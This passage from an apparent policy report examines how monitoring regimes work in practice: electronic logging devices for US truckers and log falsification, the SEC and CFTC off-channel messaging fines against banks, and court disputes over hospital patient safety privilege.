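Hours violations fell by more than half overall and fell again when the penalties rose. This is strong evidence that enforcement changed how drivers managed their hours. The violation rate among single-truck owners then levelled off at 5 or 6 per cent. Scott and his colleagues think this is because officers inspect any one driver so rarely that some still find it worth breaking the limits.

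Accidents did not fall when violations did. The high accident count during light enforcement is hard to interpret because that period fell mostly in winter, so it is better to compare the same months of 2017 and 2018. Weekly accidents rose by 11.6 per cent for single-truck owners. *ELD Mandate* (Lockridge, 2022) reports a 9 per cent rise for carriers with 2 to 20 trucks. Large carriers had a slight drop that was not statistically significant.

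Over the same months, unsafe driving violations such as speeding, tailgating and frequent lane changes rose from 248 to 356 a week among single-truck owners, or about 43 per cent. They rose by 18.6 per cent at carriers with two to six trucks and by 6.5 per cent at large carriers. The size of the rise among single-truck owners is uncertain, but the other estimates are also substantial. Supply Chain Dive gives 35.3 per cent for the strict period, and the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, which describes the published version, gives 26 per cent.

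### Drivers in a hurry

The researchers' explanation is that drivers who could no longer hide extra hours tried to cover the same distance in less time. A driver who covers 660 miles in a day at an average of 55 miles an hour needs 12 hours, but could write down 11 in a paper log. With an electronic log, the driver has to average 60 miles an hour or stop short. Balthrop told Lockridge that a driver whose dashboard shows 20 minutes left has every incentive to rush.

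Criminologists call this offence displacement, in which closer monitoring of one kind of offence leads people to commit another that nobody monitors as closely. Police could stop speeding trucks before and after 2017, but the new device monitored only driving hours. Less than three weeks before the requirement began, an opponent, DiGiacomo (2017), predicted the effect in testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, warning that the devices would "force drivers to drive dangerously, causing more accidents, not less." The prediction was one of a long list of objections, but it means that the researchers did not invent the explanation to fit their results.

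The increase in unsafe driving is also evidence that hours violations really fell. If drivers had just found better ways to fake their logs, they would have had no new reason to hurry.

The evidence on accidents is weaker. Small carriers may have driven more miles in 2018, which would produce more crashes without any change in how they drove. The researchers allowed for this with an index of national freight spending, the number of registered carriers and the number of inspections, but none of them measures how far small carriers drove. They concluded only that small carriers' crashes did not fall relative to large carriers' and may have risen, and they invited others to repeat the analysis.

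The study also does not refute the government's original forecast. In 2015 the department estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. If the forecast and the study count similar crashes, that is about 2 per cent of the total, based on 1,717 accidents a week. The study could easily miss a change that small because it included only five months of strict enforcement, but its results do make a large, immediate benefit unlikely.

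Critics told Balthrop that crashes caused by fatigue would have been a fairer test, since the hours limits are meant to prevent fatigue. He replied that fatigue is difficult to measure, and that crashes of any kind depend on so much else that driving violations are a more reliable sign of behaviour. Both points are reasonable. The devices may have prevented some crashes by tired drivers while hurried drivers caused others, and these effects can't be distinguished in the total number of crashes.

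Another critic, named Bryan in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, accepted the findings on crashes but disputed those on speeding. In the data he had seen, speeding violations had decreased. He credited tracking systems, which carriers often buy along with their logging devices and which let the office see each truck's speed. His account conflicts with the study less than it seems to. An employee whose manager can see the truck's speed has a reason to slow down, but an owner with a single truck has no manager, and unsafe driving rose most in that group.

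### Why earlier adopters crashed less

The best evidence in favour of the devices came from a study the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute completed for the FMCSA in 2014. Trucks with electronic recorders had 11.7 per cent fewer crashes per mile than trucks without them. Their rate of preventable crashes, those the carrier judged its driver could have avoided, was 5.1 per cent lower.

That study compared trucks at carriers that had chosen to install recorders before the law required it. Such carriers may also hire more carefully, buy newer trucks and monitor their drivers' speed, and these practices may explain part of the difference in crashes. There is slight evidence of this in the figures. If recorders work by keeping tired drivers off the road, the difference should be largest for preventable crashes, but it was smaller for those than for crashes as a whole.

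Scott and his colleagues studied carriers that installed the devices because they had to. These carriers were also less able to adjust. A large firm can leave spare trailers at a customer's warehouse, so its driver can drop one and hook up another. A small carrier usually can't afford spare trailers, so its driver has to wait while the customer loads or unloads. The same hours limit therefore leaves the small carrier's driver less time to drive.

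Both results can be right, because recorders may accompany safer driving at a carrier that has chosen them, manages speed and loses little time at the dock, yet produce no benefit when the law imposes them on a driver without those advantages. The 11.7 per cent figure was a poor guide to the effect of a mandate, because the earlier study had not covered the carriers that the mandate affected. The subheading of FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* states that the government cannot confirm whether the requirement has made roads safer.

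### Logs edited to order

Some carriers also falsified the electronic record. In sworn statements, drivers at Extra Mile International, a 200-truck carrier, alleged that its logging device came with an editing service that routinely gave them extra hours on demand. In May 2026 the FMCSA revoked 12 devices, two of which had the same address and owners as the device in those allegations, according to CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026).

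The largest action came on 12 November 2026, when 133 devices left the FMCSA's list of registered models. The agency revoked 121, and manufacturers withdrew the other 12. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the agency accused some providers of letting carriers call a support line to erase driving time and create rest periods while the truck was on the road. It accused others of uploading false logs during a roadside inspection.

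Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour. Speeds like this can appear when a forger deletes driving hours but leaves the distance unchanged. Distance is harder to delete because the truck really does end up in another city. A 300-mile run at 60 miles an hour takes five hours. If the log shows the truck covering it at 130, the run appears to take about two hours and 20 minutes, and the driver appears to have more than two and a half extra hours of legal driving left. An officer can catch this by checking the speeds, but a more careful forger would also alter the places and distances.

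Device makers certify their own products and sell them to the carriers whose conduct the devices are supposed to record, so a maker that offers to edit logs can win business from carriers that want to cheat. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Securing Our Roads* (2026) lists tighter vetting of devices, introduced in December 2025, among the department's achievements. The FMCSA had said the new process would block bad devices before they reached its list of devices, as CCJ reported in *FMCSA moves against non-compliant ELDs* (2025), but this does not remove those already on the list.

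Revoking electronic logging devices one at a time may not work well. Researchers at the National Motor Freight Traffic Association think that dozens of registered devices may run on the same few software platforms (Wilkens, 2026, *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations*). If so, a carrier could replace a revoked device with another that has the same flaw. The American Trucking Associations, which represents carriers, wants independent certification of devices, better fraud detection and closer oversight of providers (Lockridge, 2026, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*).

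Revocation also affects carriers that bought a listed device in good faith. They have 60 days to replace it, after which officers can order their drivers off the road, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026). Drivers may use paper logs in the meantime, according to CDLLife's *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs from list* (2026), although paper logs are even easier to falsify than electronic ones. The FMCSA can reverse a removal. In *FORZA ELD reinstated after FMCSA crackdown*, Guthrie (2026) reported one reinstatement on 19 November.

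Nobody knows how common altered logs are. The FMCSA revoked 38 devices in 2025, over 80 per cent more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). This increase may not mean that cheating spread, because revocations also rise when officials look harder. Counts of incident reports have the same weakness.

Roadside checks give only a minimum estimate of tampering and false records, because inspectors would miss a forgery good enough to look like a clean log. During a three-day campaign in May 2026, inspectors in North America issued 146 orders taking drivers off the road for tampering with a logging device, according to Truckers News' *Roadcheck results*. FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026) reports 53,271 driver inspections, so inspectors found tampering in about one of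 every 365. They issued another 266 orders for false records.

Inspectors also have to tell forged entries from mistakes. In 2025 they recorded 58,382 violations for false logs, the second most common driver violation. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which sets inspection standards, accepts that drivers make some wrong entries because they misunderstand the rules, as CDLLife notes in *Expect extra scrutiny on ELD tampering and load securement during Roadcheck 2026* (2026). For 2026 the alliance made tampering with the device a separate ground for taking a driver off the road (Tank Transport, 2026). This resembles Reason's distinction between honest error and deliberate violation, although here the driver may lose work for tampering that the carrier arranged.

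There is some evidence that pursuing tampering finds dangerous carriers. The alliance used two years of crash records to compare carriers cited for tampering during the May campaign with the rest. *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the cited carriers had an estimated crash rate 55.7 per cent higher, and that inspectors took their drivers and vehicles off the road more often. The alliance warns that this is only an association. Tired drivers may be causing the extra crashes, or a carrier that fakes its logs may also neglect its brakes. In either case, a falsified log helps inspectors decide which trucks to stop.

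Carriers can also improve their official record legally, by asking the FMCSA to exclude from their safety scores any crashes their drivers could not have prevented. In an earlier study that Lockridge describes, Scott and Balthrop found that carriers with more than 5,000 trucks disputed 763 of their 8,291 crashes, while single-truck carriers, which have no staff to file the paperwork, disputed 23 of 15,935. Counting only the crashes for which carriers remained at fault made large firms look 25 per cent safer relative to independent drivers, but did not improve predictions of future crashes.

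Enforcement improved the behaviour that the devices measured, but it did not shorten waits at warehouses or change how carriers pay, so drivers were still under pressure to cover the miles. Some drivers responded by driving faster, and some carriers by paying for false logs. Independent certification would make logs harder to falsify, but could push more drivers to drive faster. Measuring speed as well might help, though Balthrop expects compulsory speed limiters to have side effects, such as frustrating motorists stuck behind two slow trucks. He and his colleagues suggest studying more flexible hours rules instead, so that a driver held up at a dock has less time to make up on the road.

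## Bankers' messages in the United States: staff who moved off the recorded channel

A firm archives a banker's message only if the banker sends it through a system the firm records, whereas a trucker's log starts automatically when the truck moves. A trader can therefore avoid the record by using a personal phone. From 2021, two American agencies fined financial firms about $3.4 billion for failing to keep business messages, many of which staff had sent from personal phones.

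### From a message to a penalty

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, requires brokers to preserve communications about their business. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has similar rules for futures and for swaps, which are contracts to exchange one stream of payments for another. A swap dealer must keep every written or spoken communication about quotes, bids, instructions and prices that leads to a trade.

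FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, also requires firms to review the messages they keep. Its *3110. Supervision* requires a firm to supervise everyone who works in its securities business and to have procedures for reviewing letters, emails and internal messages. A registered principal, an employee licensed to supervise others, must carry out the reviews and record them in writing. The reviews should identify customer complaints and anything else that securities law requires the firm to check. Supervisors generally may not oversee their own work or have their pay set by people they oversee.

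The same rule requires a firm to screen trades for signs of insider trading or manipulation and promptly investigate suspicious ones, which in practice means reading the trader's messages. If the firm does investment banking and concludes that someone broke the law, it has five business days to give FINRA the results, including any discipline it imposed. The archive therefore exists partly so that supervisors and regulators can use it against the people who wrote the messages. Unlike flight data, it has no gatekeeper to keep a trader's name from management.

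Traders knew that regulators used these records. In the LIBOR cases, which concerned the rigging of a benchmark interest rate, investigators quoted requests traders had sent each other over recorded chat systems. The law firm Clifford Chance notes this in *Evidentiary Trends in the CFTC's Market Enforcement Program* and suggests that traders may have thought WhatsApp was beyond the authorities' reach.

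### What was on the phones

The first large case was against JPMorgan. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), the bank's brokerage arm admitted that from at least January 2018 to November 2020 its employees often discussed business by text, WhatsApp and personal email, and that it had preserved none of these messages. Employees did not hide the practice within the firm, and managing directors and other senior supervisors, whose job was to enforce the policy, used these channels too.

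In September 2022 the SEC (2022) charged 16 more firms over "off-channel" communications, meaning business messages sent outside the systems a firm records. The firms had collected messages from the personal phones of a sample of bankers and traders. The practice involved supervisors and senior executives at all 16 firms. The law firm Reed Smith notes that in many instances nearly everyone sampled had used an unapproved channel.

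At the Japanese bank Nomura, the sample was 30 people, ranging from associates to managing directors. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Nomura Global Financial Products Inc* found that the vast majority had broken the bank's policy, and that their messages implicated hundreds of colleagues. Neither agency explained how the firms chose their samples, so the proportions may not hold for a whole workforce. Still, the firms admitted that the practice was widespread, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

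The CFTC's *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A.* gives the most detailed account of deliberate concealment, which took place on one of the bank's swaps desks. Around autumn 2015, some of the desk's traders started a group chat by ordinary text message. In late 2020 or early 2021, the head of the desk, a managing director, told several of them to switch to WhatsApp. He also reminded them to delete their messages routinely, and did so more often in the first months of 2021. One Sunday in February, he phoned an outside broker and asked him to delete their conversations too. In March, when the bank already knew that the CFTC was investigating some of the desk's trading, he started a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had one of the traders set its messages to disappear after a day.

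In May the CFTC told the bank that it wanted to speak to him about unapproved messaging. He turned off the automatic deletion and began telling his traders to use the bank's own systems. The group still sent about 250 more messages in the Signal chat before closing it in August. In some of them, traders asked for his approval or advice before making a trade. He continued to supervise the desk until he resigned in 2022.

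In March 2019 the CFTC asked several Nomura traders to preserve messages on their personal phones. Traders deleted some anyway, including a senior trader who encouraged others to do the same and then testified falsely that he had complied. Both banks admitted the wider failure to keep records, but neither admitted nor denied these findings about deletion.

### The fines, and credit for confessing

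JPMorgan paid $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the CFTC (2021). The 16 firms in the September 2022 round agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion, and the CFTC (2022) fined 11 institutions more than $710 million on the same day. Bank of America paid the CFTC $100 million, while the other largest banks each paid $75 million. The CFTC did not explain the difference, but the conduct of Bank of America's swaps desk is a likely reason.

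The SEC reported $2.3 billion in penalties from 95 actions since its 2022 fiscal year, which began in October 2021, in an official statement carried by CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It had earlier counted more than 100 firms and more than $2 billion in penalties (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024). The number of firms is higher than the number of actions, probably because one action can cover several affiliated companies. The CFTC had imposed $1.091 billion on 18 institutions by August 2023. Together, the two agencies' penalties come to about $3.4 billion, and the true total is somewhat higher because the CFTC continued to bring cases. In March 2024, for example, it fined U.S. Bank $6 million and the brokerage Oppenheimer $1 million (CFTC, 2024). Adding the agencies' counts of firms would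 count many of the big banks twice.

From the start, the SEC also encouraged firms to report themselves. When it announced the JPMorgan settlement, it gave an email address for firms that thought their records were deficient. In August 2023, when another group of firms paid $289 million, the SEC's enforcement director advised the rest to "self-report, cooperate and remediate", according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *SEC Announces Charges Against Broker-Dealer Firms for Recordkeeping Failures* (2023).

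The SEC did reward firms that took this advice. A year later, 26 firms settled for between $400,000 and $50 million each, and the three that had reported themselves paid between $1.6 million and $5.5 million (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *SEC Enforcement Sweep Regarding Off-Channel Communications Net 26 More Settlements*). In September 2024, 11 firms paid a combined $88.2 million, while a twelfth, Qatalyst Partners, paid nothing because it had reported itself and worked to comply (InvestmentNews, *SEC hits nearly a dozen firms with $88M in penalties*, 2024). According to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2024), two of the 11 paid significantly less because they had reported themselves, and an investment adviser in a separate case also paid no penalty.

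The size of the discount is hard to work out from these amounts. At least one firm that had not reported itself paid $400,000, less than any of the three self-reporters in its group, presumably because it was much smaller. Few firms reported themselves, only three of the 26 in August 2024 and three of the 12 in September, although the SEC had been inviting them to for well over two years. A firm that reported itself exchanged a small chance of a large fine for a near certainty of a smaller penalty, and many evidently preferred to wait.

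Denmark encouraged air traffic controllers to report their own mistakes by protecting those who did, whereas in the American cases the credit for coming forward went to the firm. To report itself, a firm had to find out what its employees had been sending, and settlements before 2025 required it to tell the SEC when it disciplined anyone for off-channel messages. A firm could therefore lower its own penalty by exposing its staff. The agencies' announcements of these cases mention no comparable credit for a trader who volunteers the contents of a phone, so the trader's safest course was still to say nothing.

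### Why staff left the recorded channel

Some regulators were sure why staff had moved off the recorded channel. CFTC commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero (2023) supported the case against the Bank of Nova Scotia, and wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero In Support of Enforcement Action* that bank staff used WhatsApp and private texts "to avoid regulatory oversight".

That description fits the Bank of America desk in early 2021. The instructions to delete became more frequent around the time of the CFTC's investigation, and by then the bank was already issuing phones with approved, recorded messaging, so the traders had another way to text. But the investigation did not cause the traders to start texting, because they started in 2015 and their group chat was about five years old before the first deletions that the CFTC dates.

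Another CFTC commissioner, Kristin Johnson, acknowledged in a statement published by the CFTC in 2022 that chat apps on personal phones may offer "faster and easier communication". Convenience would explain why so many people used them for business, at so many firms and at every rank, including supervisors. A trader is not hiding from a manager who is in the same chat, although both could be hiding from the compliance department.

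Clients' habits may have contributed, since a salesperson whose customer writes on WhatsApp will be tempted to answer there. However, many of the messages at Bank of America and Nomura were between colleagues, so no client could have chosen the app. On the Bank of America desk, the request to change apps came from inside the bank, when the desk head asked two outside brokers to move to Signal.

The practice began before the pandemic. In 2018, Bank of America reviewed the messages of eleven employees and found that a co-head of global rates trading had hundreds on unapproved channels. FX News Group's *CFTC imposes $30M fine on Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce* reports violations going back to at least September 2018. Working from home may well have made the habit worse, but checking this would require monthly counts of messages, which the agencies did not publish.

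The orders are much better evidence of what people did than of why. Deleting messages after a request to preserve them reveals a motive, but texting a colleague about a price does not, because the text looks the same whether the sender was evading review or simply found texting convenient. The orders establish that fear of investigators led to the deletions. Convenience probably explains most of the texting, but the orders don't establish that.

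Staff may have left the recorded channel for convenience or because they didn't want their messages read. A firm could test this by giving them an approved app that is as easy to use as WhatsApp and records everything. Most people who had only wanted convenience would switch, while those who stayed away would have something to hide, or at least a strong dislike of being read. Bank of America's phones were a rough version of this test, and staff on the swaps desk still avoided the recorded channel. But that desk came to light through an investigation of its trading, so its behaviour is weak evidence about the rest of the bank.

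### Punishment without proof of harm

The main objection to the fines is that the agencies punished firms for missing messages without establishing that anyone had lost money. In Marx's terms, they disciplined firms by rule rather than by outcome. The SEC now shares this objection, and complained in its 2026 statement that the cases had "identified no direct investor harm" and had not benefited investors.

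The SEC's earlier leaders thought the objection missed the purpose of the records. Gurbir Grewal, then the director of enforcement, argued that when someone alleges wrongdoing, the agency must be able to examine a firm's books to find out what happened. Without the messages, the agency loses the most likely proof of harm. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, cited the foreign exchange scandal of 2013 as an example of misconduct that took place over unofficial channels.

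JPMorgan acknowledged that it had deprived SEC staff of evidence for long periods and sometimes permanently, and an SEC official said that this had hindered several investigations. Bank of America found at least one message that it should have handed over under an earlier subpoena. It could not confirm that its answers to other subpoenas were complete, because its employees had deleted so much.

The firms recovered large numbers of messages from the phones they sampled, which partly shows what the archives had missed. Neither agency's announcement in September 2022 mentioned finding fraud against customers in those messages. This is some evidence that most of the missing messages were innocent, but it is weak evidence about the ones people deliberately deleted, which nobody could sample.

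The CFTC accused Gorman, a trader at Nomura, of trying in 2015 to push down the price of swaps while a bond issuer was pricing a new issue, and of deleting WhatsApp messages that it had asked him to keep. According to Investment Executive's *CFTC sanctions cover up, dismisses crime*, he was penalized $90,000 for false statements, and the CFTC's order dismissed the manipulation charges. Such cases can be hard to interpret. Here, there may have been no manipulation, or the proof may have been deleted with the messages.

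A trader who has manipulated a price gains by deleting messages whenever the penalty for deletion is smaller than the penalty the messages would have brought. This is the best argument for fining firms heavily over missing records, since otherwise the worst offenders gain the most by destroying them. It is a better argument for punishing deletion than for punishing every stray text. Investigators also have other evidence, such as trading data, which traders cannot move to WhatsApp. Clifford Chance describes a manipulation case that the CFTC resolved in 2022 mainly from such data.

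### Second thoughts at the SEC

In January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, the SEC settled with another 12 firms for a total of $63.1 million, according to Private Equity Law Report's *SEC Fines 12 Firms $63.1 Million in New Off-Channel Communications Settlements*. The terms were easier than before. The firms could carry out an internal audit instead of hiring an outside compliance consultant or reporting employee discipline to the SEC, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC Enters Into Off-Channel Settlements With Twelve Additional Firms*.

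The new terms also spared firms trouble with FINRA. The earlier settlements had disqualified 77 FINRA members under securities law, so each had to apply to remain a member and accept a plan of heightened supervision. Sixteen of the firms that had settled earlier, including LPL and Raymond James, asked the SEC for the January terms. The SEC refused in April 2025, saying "settlor's remorse" was no reason to reopen a final agreement, as quoted in Simpson Thacher's *SEC Denies Motions Challenging Settlement Terms for Off-Channel Communications* (2025). ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Working to Modify Firms' SEC Texting Settlements* (2025) reports that Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented because she thought the earlier group was being treated unfairly. In June the SEC turned down more firms, including Perella Weinberg and Kroll, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Denies Requests to Modify More Texting Settlements*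 (2025).

FINRA was more sympathetic. In *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements*, two of its executives, Cook and Ruppert, announced that FINRA would cut back the supervision plans, partly because firms that had committed very similar violations should have similar continuing duties. It could not abolish the plans because the SEC's orders had triggered them.

In April 2026 the SEC went much further and called the whole series of cases a misreading of securities law and a misuse of its resources. An agency can regret a case and still hold the parties to the settlement without contradicting itself, but this leaves firms, including those that had asked for easier terms ten months earlier, bound by penalties that the SEC no longer defends. The SEC now focuses on fraud and on charging individuals, who featured in about two-thirds of the standalone cases it filed in fiscal 2025. It has also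 dropped its general policy of forbidding those who settle to deny its allegations in public, the subject of Katten's *A Major Change in SEC Enforcement Settlements*.

The duty to keep messages is still in force. White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* says the SEC might still add off-channel charges to cases about other violations. FINRA has asked its members how to modernise rules that predate current technology.

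The fines seem to have made firms work harder at keeping records, according to Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance*, an analysis from late 2025. However, there is no public count of how many firms now archive WhatsApp and how many have only banned more apps. The difference matters because a ban can leave a firm with an archive that looks complete while the same conversations continue elsewhere. Bank of America and Nomura both had bans throughout. In 2019, after the CFTC raised the problem, Nomura acknowledged that unapproved messaging was pervasive and described the steps it was taking, yet its staff were still messaging this way in September 2021. Warnings and written policies had plainly not been enough, which is a point in favour of the fines.

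The outside consultants' reports may contain better evidence. Settlements before 2025 required each firm's consultant to review its messaging policies and assess its progress a year later. FINRA has examined some of the firms and read some of the reports, but Cook and Ruppert do not disclose what the consultants found. If the consultants sampled personal phones again, their results could show whether staff had returned to the recorded channels or had just become more careful about what they left on their phones.

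## Hospital safety records in the United States: when one document serves both purposes

American hospitals keep records for several purposes. Patients and courts can demand medical records, and many states require hospitals to report incidents. A hospital may also write an internal analysis of what went wrong, meant only for learning. Since 2005, a federal law has kept many of these analyses out of court. Hospitals and injured patients have argued since then over documents that seem to be more than one type of record.

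### A fall in Paducah

In May 2022 Marietta Jones, a patient at Baptist Health Paducah in Kentucky, fell on her way to the bathroom with a caregiver beside her. Staff discovered the next day that she had broken her hip. Her illness had left her in an altered mental state, and she had no memory of the fall.

Jones sued and asked for all incident reports. The hospital refused to hand over an eight-page report, which staff wrote on the day she fell, or a 40-page root cause analysis, a later study of why she fell and how to prevent another fall. The trial judge found that her medical record contained nothing about where or how she fell, and ordered the hospital to produce the report and the factual parts of the analysis.

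The Kentucky Supreme Court let Jones have the report but no part of the analysis. In *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen*, Justice Bisig (2025) explained that the federal privilege covers all of a protected document, including the facts in it. Jones could still seek those facts by questioning staff under oath or requesting other documents.

### What the 2005 Act protects

Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act after a 1999 report, *To Err is Human*, estimated that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. The report attributed most errors to faulty systems rather than reckless individuals. A Senate committee concluded that fear of lawsuits was the main reason hospitals were not sharing information about errors.

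The Act set up a voluntary scheme. A hospital that joins creates a "patient safety evaluation system", its process for collecting and analysing information to report to a patient safety organisation. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) certifies these organisations, which study errors, advise hospitals on preventing them, and contribute to a national network of databases.

The Act protects "patient safety work product". A document can qualify if the hospital prepares it for a patient safety organisation and sends it there, or if the organisation produces it. In both cases, the document must be capable of improving care. Separately, a document can qualify if it records the deliberations or analysis of the hospital's evaluation system, or reveals that the hospital reported something.

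Medical records, billing and discharge information, and other original records never qualify for protection. Information the hospital collects or keeps separately from its evaluation system doesn't qualify either, even if the hospital sends a copy to a patient safety organisation. A hospital can take a document out of the system to meet a state reporting duty, but the document then loses its protection.

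Courts and disciplinary bodies cannot demand work product or accept it as evidence. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it in identifiable form risks a civil penalty. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell*, Justice Scott (2014) put the maximum at $11,000 per violation.

Justice Pariente (2017) lists all the exceptions in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc*. A judge may allow work product into a criminal case after reading it privately, but only if it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. A hospital may disclose work product if every provider identified in it agrees, or release a version that identifies nobody. It may also share work product with its accrediting body, and someone who reasonably believes a crime has occurred may give the police the work product they need.

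The privilege limits outsiders' use of work product much more than the hospital's. Under the rule that implements the Act, HHS's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), a hospital may use work product internally for any purpose, including discipline. The Act forbids employers to punish someone for reporting in good faith, but this protection does not cover the error the report reveals. The Act gives American nurses neither a gatekeeper to keep their names from management, as airline pilots have, nor the immunity from prosecutors and employers that Danish air traffic controllers have when they report.

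### When the state requires the same report

Luvetta Goff died after elective spine surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital in January 2011. That day a surgical nurse entered a report in a web-based system that sent its contents to a patient safety organisation every 45 days. The hospital's staff kept incident reports only in this system. Kentucky also required hospitals to keep incident reports, so the nurse's report had to serve as both the record the state required and protected work product. When Goff's estate asked for the report, her surgeons claimed it was privileged under federal law.

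A lower court had held that the privilege covered only a hospital's examination of its own conduct. Scott rejected that limit because the Act also protects data and reports. But he held that a hospital cannot make a state-mandated report privileged by storing it only in the protected system. The trial judge was to read the document privately and release whatever such a report would normally contain.

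Two of the six justices dissented. They agreed that the estate was entitled to the information, but wanted it to come from the hospital's ordinary records. They argued that hospitals would be less willing to take part if judges could search the protected system. Only three justices supported Scott's reasoning, so it did not bind later courts.

In May 2016, HHS issued guidance titled *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005*, which described two abuses. Some providers kept a required record only in the protected system, told regulators that this met the requirement, and told everyone else that the record was privileged. Others made the required record outside the system, put a copy inside, destroyed the original, and refused to release the copy. HHS said that a record required by a health regulator is an original record wherever the provider stores it. It advised providers to keep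 required records separate from work product.

Kentucky's court adopted much of this four months later in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse*, a case about a woman who died after keyhole surgery. Justice Keller (2016) sought a middle ground between the two sides in *Tibbs*. If a hospital proves that it has met its state reporting duties, judges have no reason to look inside its protected system. If it has not met them, a judge may look there and release what the missing reports should have contained. This gives hospitals a good reason to write the required reports properly.

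### Florida's constitutional right to know

Florida's voters had gone further than Kentucky's regulators. In 2004 more than 80 per cent of them approved Amendment 7, which gives patients a constitutional right to a hospital's records of any "adverse medical incident", including incidents involving other patients.

Marie Charles suffered a severe neurological injury, and her family sued Southern Baptist Hospital in Jacksonville for negligence. They asked for its incident records going back to three years before her treatment. The hospital handed over the reports it had filed with the state and two internal reports about Charles. It withheld other internal reports because it was keeping them in its protected system to send to a patient safety organisation. The dispute was therefore more about whether the hospital had a history of similar errors than about what had happened to Charles.

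An appeals court ruled for the hospital, holding that the federal Act overrode Amendment 7. The parties then settled, but the Florida Supreme Court refused to drop the case, because the ruling against the amendment would otherwise have bound trial courts across the state. It reversed the ruling 5-2, WUSF reported in *Justices Rule Medical Documents Must Be Disclosed*. Pariente reasoned that Florida law required hospitals to create these reports and gave patients a right to see them, so they had never been work product. Otherwise a hospital could decide what patients would see by choosing where to file it. In October 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*.

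### The law since then

Later decisions have narrowed the effect of *Charles*. In *Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc. v. Wiles* (Nordby, 2022), a Florida appeals court considered a report that a hospital employee wrote 12 days after a difficult birth. The court held that the report was privileged, despite Amendment 7, because the hospital had sent it to a patient safety organisation and state law had not required it. Florida requires reports of incidents that cause certain serious injuries, but doctors had not diagnosed such an injury when the employee wrote this one. They later found that the child had cerebral palsy.

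The family's supporters disputed the premise. A brief from the American Association for Justice, an association of trial lawyers, *Wiles v. Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc* (2023), described the report as one the hospital had made and kept under state record-keeping rules. The case settled before the Florida Supreme Court could decide it. The same appeals court also protected a report about a visitor who slipped and fell, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Hospital's Slip & Fall Report Protected From Discovery* (2023).

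A federal appeals court dealt most directly with files that serve two purposes. BayCare Medical Group had dismissed a doctor, Tara Loux, after surgical errors, and she wanted its files on doctors who had made errors and kept their jobs. BayCare used those files for peer review and risk management as well as for its patient safety work. The trial judge ruled that files with a second purpose could not be privileged. In *In re BayCare Medical Group, Inc*, Judge Brasher (2024) found no such rule in the Act. Privilege depended on whether a file recorded the evaluation system's analysis and whether it also existed separately from that system. BayCare had written its state reports as separate documents, much as the 2016 guidance advised.

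The trial judge then read the files privately and ruled that they were privileged (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital’s Patient Safety Data*, 2024). A hospital may therefore use such files to discipline a doctor but withhold them from a doctor who thinks the discipline was unequal. But Brasher warned that BayCare might lose the privilege if it quoted the files in its own defence.

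Hospitals also lose cases when they cannot prove what they did with a document. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, a Pennsylvania court refused to protect an event report because the hospital had to send it to a patient safety organisation, not just store it in a system linked to one. In 2026 a New York appeals court ordered disclosure for a similar reason. Wilson Elser's *The New York Appellate Division’s First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026) points out that the hospital relied on the part of the definition that covers deliberations and analysis, which does not mention sending anything. The court in Brasher also read that part as not requiring a document to be sent, so courts disagree about whether it does.

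A hospital is safest if it writes the report its state requires, keeps that report outside the protected system, and sends its analysis to a patient safety organisation in a separate document. But it may be unsure which reports the state requires. The Kentucky regulation in Jones's case required hospitals only to have effective procedures for tracking incidents. The hospital's own policy required nurses to complete a report on every fall before the end of the shift, and Bisig treated that report as one the state required. A hospital with a stricter reporting policy may therefore have more documents to hand over.

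### What families can learn

Defenders of privilege usually argue that it withholds documents but leaves the facts available. That argument is strong when the patient or a relative saw what happened, but Jones has to rely on the eight-page report and on what the caregiver can remember years later. If the report lacks detail, the best account of her fall may be in the 40 pages she cannot read. Separating the documents also gives hospitals a reason to keep required reports short and put anything embarrassing in the analysis, although none of these rulings found that a hospital had done so.

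The Wiles family's position was harder because the state's reporting requirement depended on what doctors had diagnosed at the time, and some injuries to newborns take months or years to recognise. State law can also protect records that the federal Act does not. Henry reports in *Iowa’s highest court says error-reporting document is confidential* that an Iowa confidentiality law prevented a patient who was suing the university hospital from obtaining an incident report.

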